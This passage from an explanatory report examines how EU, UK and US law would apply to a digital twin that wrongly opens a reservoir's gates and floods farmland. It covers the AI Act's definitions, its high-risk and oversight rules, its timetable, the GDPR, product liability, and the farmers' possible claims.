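The farmers need to know that a twin made the decision, which facts and prices it depended on, and who can change them. They also need to be able to challenge the decision before an independent person who can see the full record and order a change. Ben Daya and colleagues warn that an organisation can offer formal appeals that people lack the time, money or digital skills to use. An online form that asks a farmer to find the error in a neural network would be one such appeal. A better form would let the farmer say that the water was lower than the owner claims,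 and require the owner to prove otherwise.

A remedy can be money, a correction or a new rule, such as never flooding the same fields twice in one year, and it should come quickly. The High Court ended the Wivenhoe case in April 2022, more than 11 years after the flood, and InDaily Queensland expected much of the settlement to go to the lawyers and the firms that funded the claim. The reservoir's owner could pay the farmers within a month and argue with the gauge supplier afterwards.

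Farmers whose fields flood in a correct release lose just as much as those flooded by mistake, so their compensation shouldn't depend on finding a fault. But if the owner had to pay for flooded fields and not for a flooded town, the owner would always save money by keeping the gates shut. For correct releases, the townspeople could compensate the farmers instead, since on average the townspeople save more than the farmers lose.

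## What the law requires and who is liable for harm

If the reservoir's owner refuses to compensate the farmers, they need a law that makes somebody pay. No major law appears to regulate digital twins as a category. In the European Union, which rules apply depends on the twin's components and use, and several can apply to the same twin.

| What the twin is | Main EU rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
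| Software that a company supplies | Product Liability Directive | Nearly any commercial twin |
| An AI system that protects critical infrastructure | AI Act, Annex III | A twin that controls traffic lights |
| A medical device | Medical Device Regulation, often with the AI Act | A twin that sets insulin doses |
| Part of a machine | Machinery Regulation | A twin that controls a bottling line |
| A way of making decisions about individuals | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A twin that assigns hospital beds |
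| A public authority's way of making decisions | National administrative law | A twin that runs a state-owned dam |

### Is a physics-based twin an AI system?

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. A twin that opens gates clearly has some autonomy, so it counts as an AI system if it also infers how to generate its outputs, rather than only carrying out rules written by people.

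It is hard to say whether a digital twin built from the physics of flowing water counts as an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude physics-based simulations, even those that use machine learning to run faster, and software that speeds up established optimisation methods. Yet they also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques and give minimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties points out this tension in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*.

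The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also suggests that at least some optimisers count as AI systems, because its list of technologies for inspection bodies includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation".

| How the reservoir's twin chooses | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|
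| It opens the gates above a fixed water level | No |
| It uses physics and a written formula to compare two options | Probably not |
| It searches thousands of plans with model predictive control | Unclear |
| It follows a learned policy or a language-model agent | Yes |

BOS, the computer that closes the Maeslant barrier at fixed levels, would probably fall outside the definition too. This is partly reasonable, because people can inspect written rules more easily than a neural network. But a clogged gauge can give false readings to all four versions of the reservoir's twin, and the town faces the same flood whichever version the owner buys.

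### When a twin of critical infrastructure is high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components used to manage road traffic and critical digital infrastructure or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the 2026 amendment, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system intended only to improve performance has no safety function.

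The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow this further. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as a "critical entity". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same system falls outside the category when an organisation without that designation uses it.

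In the European Commission's examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, and so is software that uses live water levels to manage locks for road traffic. Software that warns grid operators of a coming power cut is not high-risk, partly because it only adds to their options. Software that forecasts imbalances in the grid is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

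The grid examples are hard to reconcile with the draft's own principle that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk, or with the half of the new definition that concerns the consequences of failure. If operators follow a forecast without checking it, a bad forecast can do as much harm as a bad command. The draft dates from May, two months before the amendment, so the Commission may still revise these examples.

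The gap is larger for the reservoir. The draft limits water supply to drinking water and waste water and omits flood control. A twin that runs a reservoir to store irrigation water and protect a town from flooding may therefore not be high-risk. It could qualify if the reservoir also supplied drinking water or generated electricity, and if the owner were a designated critical entity.

Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a good safety filter might take the twin out of the high-risk category. That makes sense only if the filter doesn't rely on the same gauge as the twin. The draft also treats several AI components with a joint purpose as one system, so a supplier couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a decision between an AI-based twin and the agent that uses it.

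### What the high-risk rules would require at the dam

If the reservoir also supplies drinking water and its twin is high-risk, the Act gives one set of duties to the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and another to the deployer, who uses it. An owner that builds its own twin has both sets.

The provider must manage risks, document the system, make it accurate and secure, and design it to log events automatically. Both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a legal case about a flood, given that the Wivenhoe case took more than 11 years. The Act doesn't specifically require the logs to include rejected options or the price of farmland, so an owner could comply and still lack a useful record of the decision.

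Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what an operator needs, but the Act sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of decisions per person. The farmers' lawyers could argue that a 30-second countdown isn't effective oversight. No court has decided such a case because these rules don't apply yet.

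The deployer's other duties include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system, and suspending its use if it becomes dangerous. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose, so one that never cleans a gauge supplying those data might well be in breach.

Affected people get much less. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure, as does the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights before using a system. The farmers could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but any fine would go to the state.

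### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of the harmonised standards as published, the one on quality management.

| Type of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
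|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Equivalent rules under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to aviation, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI systems used as safety components.

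Other systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a supplier that sells one dam twin in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid changing an old design, even though twins drift and need regular correction. Routine corrections may not count as significant changes, but the boundary is vague, and a cautious supplier might postpone a useful redesign.

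### Does a human signature make a decision human?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits.

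This probably doesn't help the farmers, since water levels and rainfall aren't personal data. It matters more for the hospital's twin, which uses patients' records. Moving a patient between two similar wards may not be significant enough, but refusing someone an intensive-care bed almost certainly is.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision counts as solely automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it is meaningfully involved. The hospital might argue that the bed manager meets this test by approving every assignment, but token approval is not enough.

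The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of 2023. A German credit agency had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a bed recommendation could legally count as an automated decision if managers nearly always follow it. The manager's 300 approvals in a row would then be a poor defence, and it would be better to show that managers reject bad recommendations much more often than good ones.

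In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. Giving them a complex formula isn't enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may help.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a defective product caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, with or without AI, whether it runs on the owner's computers or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, which might include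 a live feed of rainfall data.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the effects of connected products and any ability the product has to keep learning. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the product left their control. That defence no longer works if the defect was caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still controlled updates. A supplier that maintains the reservoir's twin therefore remains responsible for later versions as well as the first.

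The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- **Disclosure:** Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect:** The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
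- **Presumed cause:** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complex technology:** If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. In most countries they can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Even so, a claimant no longer has to find the exact fault in a neural network to win.

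The directive mainly concerns manufacturers, but the party most to blame for a twin's mistake will often be its owner. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring negligence claims by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless owners therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

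### Medical devices in the United States and the United Kingdom

Software that sets insulin doses shows how far the rules differ between countries. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, along with automated defibrillators. The US Food and Drug Administration puts automatic insulin-dosing software in its middle risk class, with special requirements. Great Britain bases its rules on older EU directives, which had no special class for closed-loop systems, but it still accepts many devices that meet the EU's current rules.

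The US and the EU also treat advisory software differently. US law excludes some of it from the definition of a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so the possibility of human review can take a twin out of device regulation altogether. In the EU, software that provides information for treatment decisions normally remains a device. The EU's approach fits the experimental evidence better, because the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could have checked them.

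Regulatory approval can also limit a manufacturer's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal approval blocks many state-law claims about a medical device's safety. A patient could therefore lose a claim over a defective design because regulators had approved the device. In the EU, approval alone is not a defense, but a manufacturer can escape liability if a legal requirement itself caused the defect.

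The UK has strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive. The act covers "goods", which should include the software inside an insulin pump but may not include a program that a hospital uses over the internet. The Law Commission is reviewing the act.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive than the GDPR about automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and, as under the GDPR, a token signature isn't enough to meet that test. The US has no general federal equivalent.

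### Who could sue over the wrongful release

Suppose the reservoir is in the EU and its twin entered service in 2027. Weed makes the gauge read 40 cm too high, the twin opens the gates, and the farmers lose 300,000 euros. They have several possible claims.

| Claim | What the farmers must prove | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability, against the makers of the gauge or twin | Defect, damage and cause | The directive excludes property used only for work |
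| Negligence, against the owner | Carelessness, damage and cause | Missing records, or a lenient standard for public bodies |
| Negligence, against the operator | The same | Nobody could have checked the gauge in 30 seconds |
| Compensation for lawful public action | An unfair burden for the public's benefit | Many owners and countries fall outside such rules |

The product claim looks strong at first. Weed is foreseeable in a reservoir, and a court could well find a twin defective if one clogged gauge can make it flood farmland. Arguing that the owner should have cleaned the gauge wouldn't reduce what the twin's maker owed the farmers, because another party's fault doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability to the victim.

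The type of damage limits what the farmers could recover under the directive, which covers injury and private property but excludes property that people use exclusively for work, such as most fields of crops. Companies cannot claim under it at all. If 280,000 euros of the loss were crops and soil and 20,000 were damage to a farmhouse, the farmers could recover at most 20,000. An owner that built the twin for its own use could count as its manufacturer, but the same exclusion would apply.

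Most of the money therefore depends on a negligence claim against the owner. The farmers would have to show that the water was really at 10.0 m, that a careful owner would have installed a second gauge, and that the gates would then have stayed shut. The last point is fairly easy to prove with a good decision record, because rerunning the twin with the correct level would show it.

The other two points are harder. The owner may have the only records of the water level. The new directive's disclosure rules don't apply to negligence claims, so the farmers depend on national rules of evidence. The owner might also show that dams of this kind normally have one gauge. If the owner is a public body, the court may apply a more lenient standard, as the Australian appeal court did in the Wivenhoe case.

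The farmers could sue the operator too, but the operator had no fair chance to discover the fault and probably couldn't pay. In many countries an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work anyway. An owner that loses in court can try to recover the money from the gauge supplier or the integrator, although its contracts may limit the amount.

If the release was correct, the farmers would have no defect or carelessness to prove. Some countries have a separate remedy for such losses. Dutch administrative law, for example, provides compensation when a public authority acts lawfully but places a disproportionate burden on a few people.

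American farmers below a federal dam would face different rules. A 1928 statute protects the federal government from many claims for flood damage, but the Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes for public use. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), a case about timber damaged by releases from a federal dam, the Supreme Court held that even temporary flooding can be a taking. A takings claim doesn't require proof that anyone, or any software, made a mistake.
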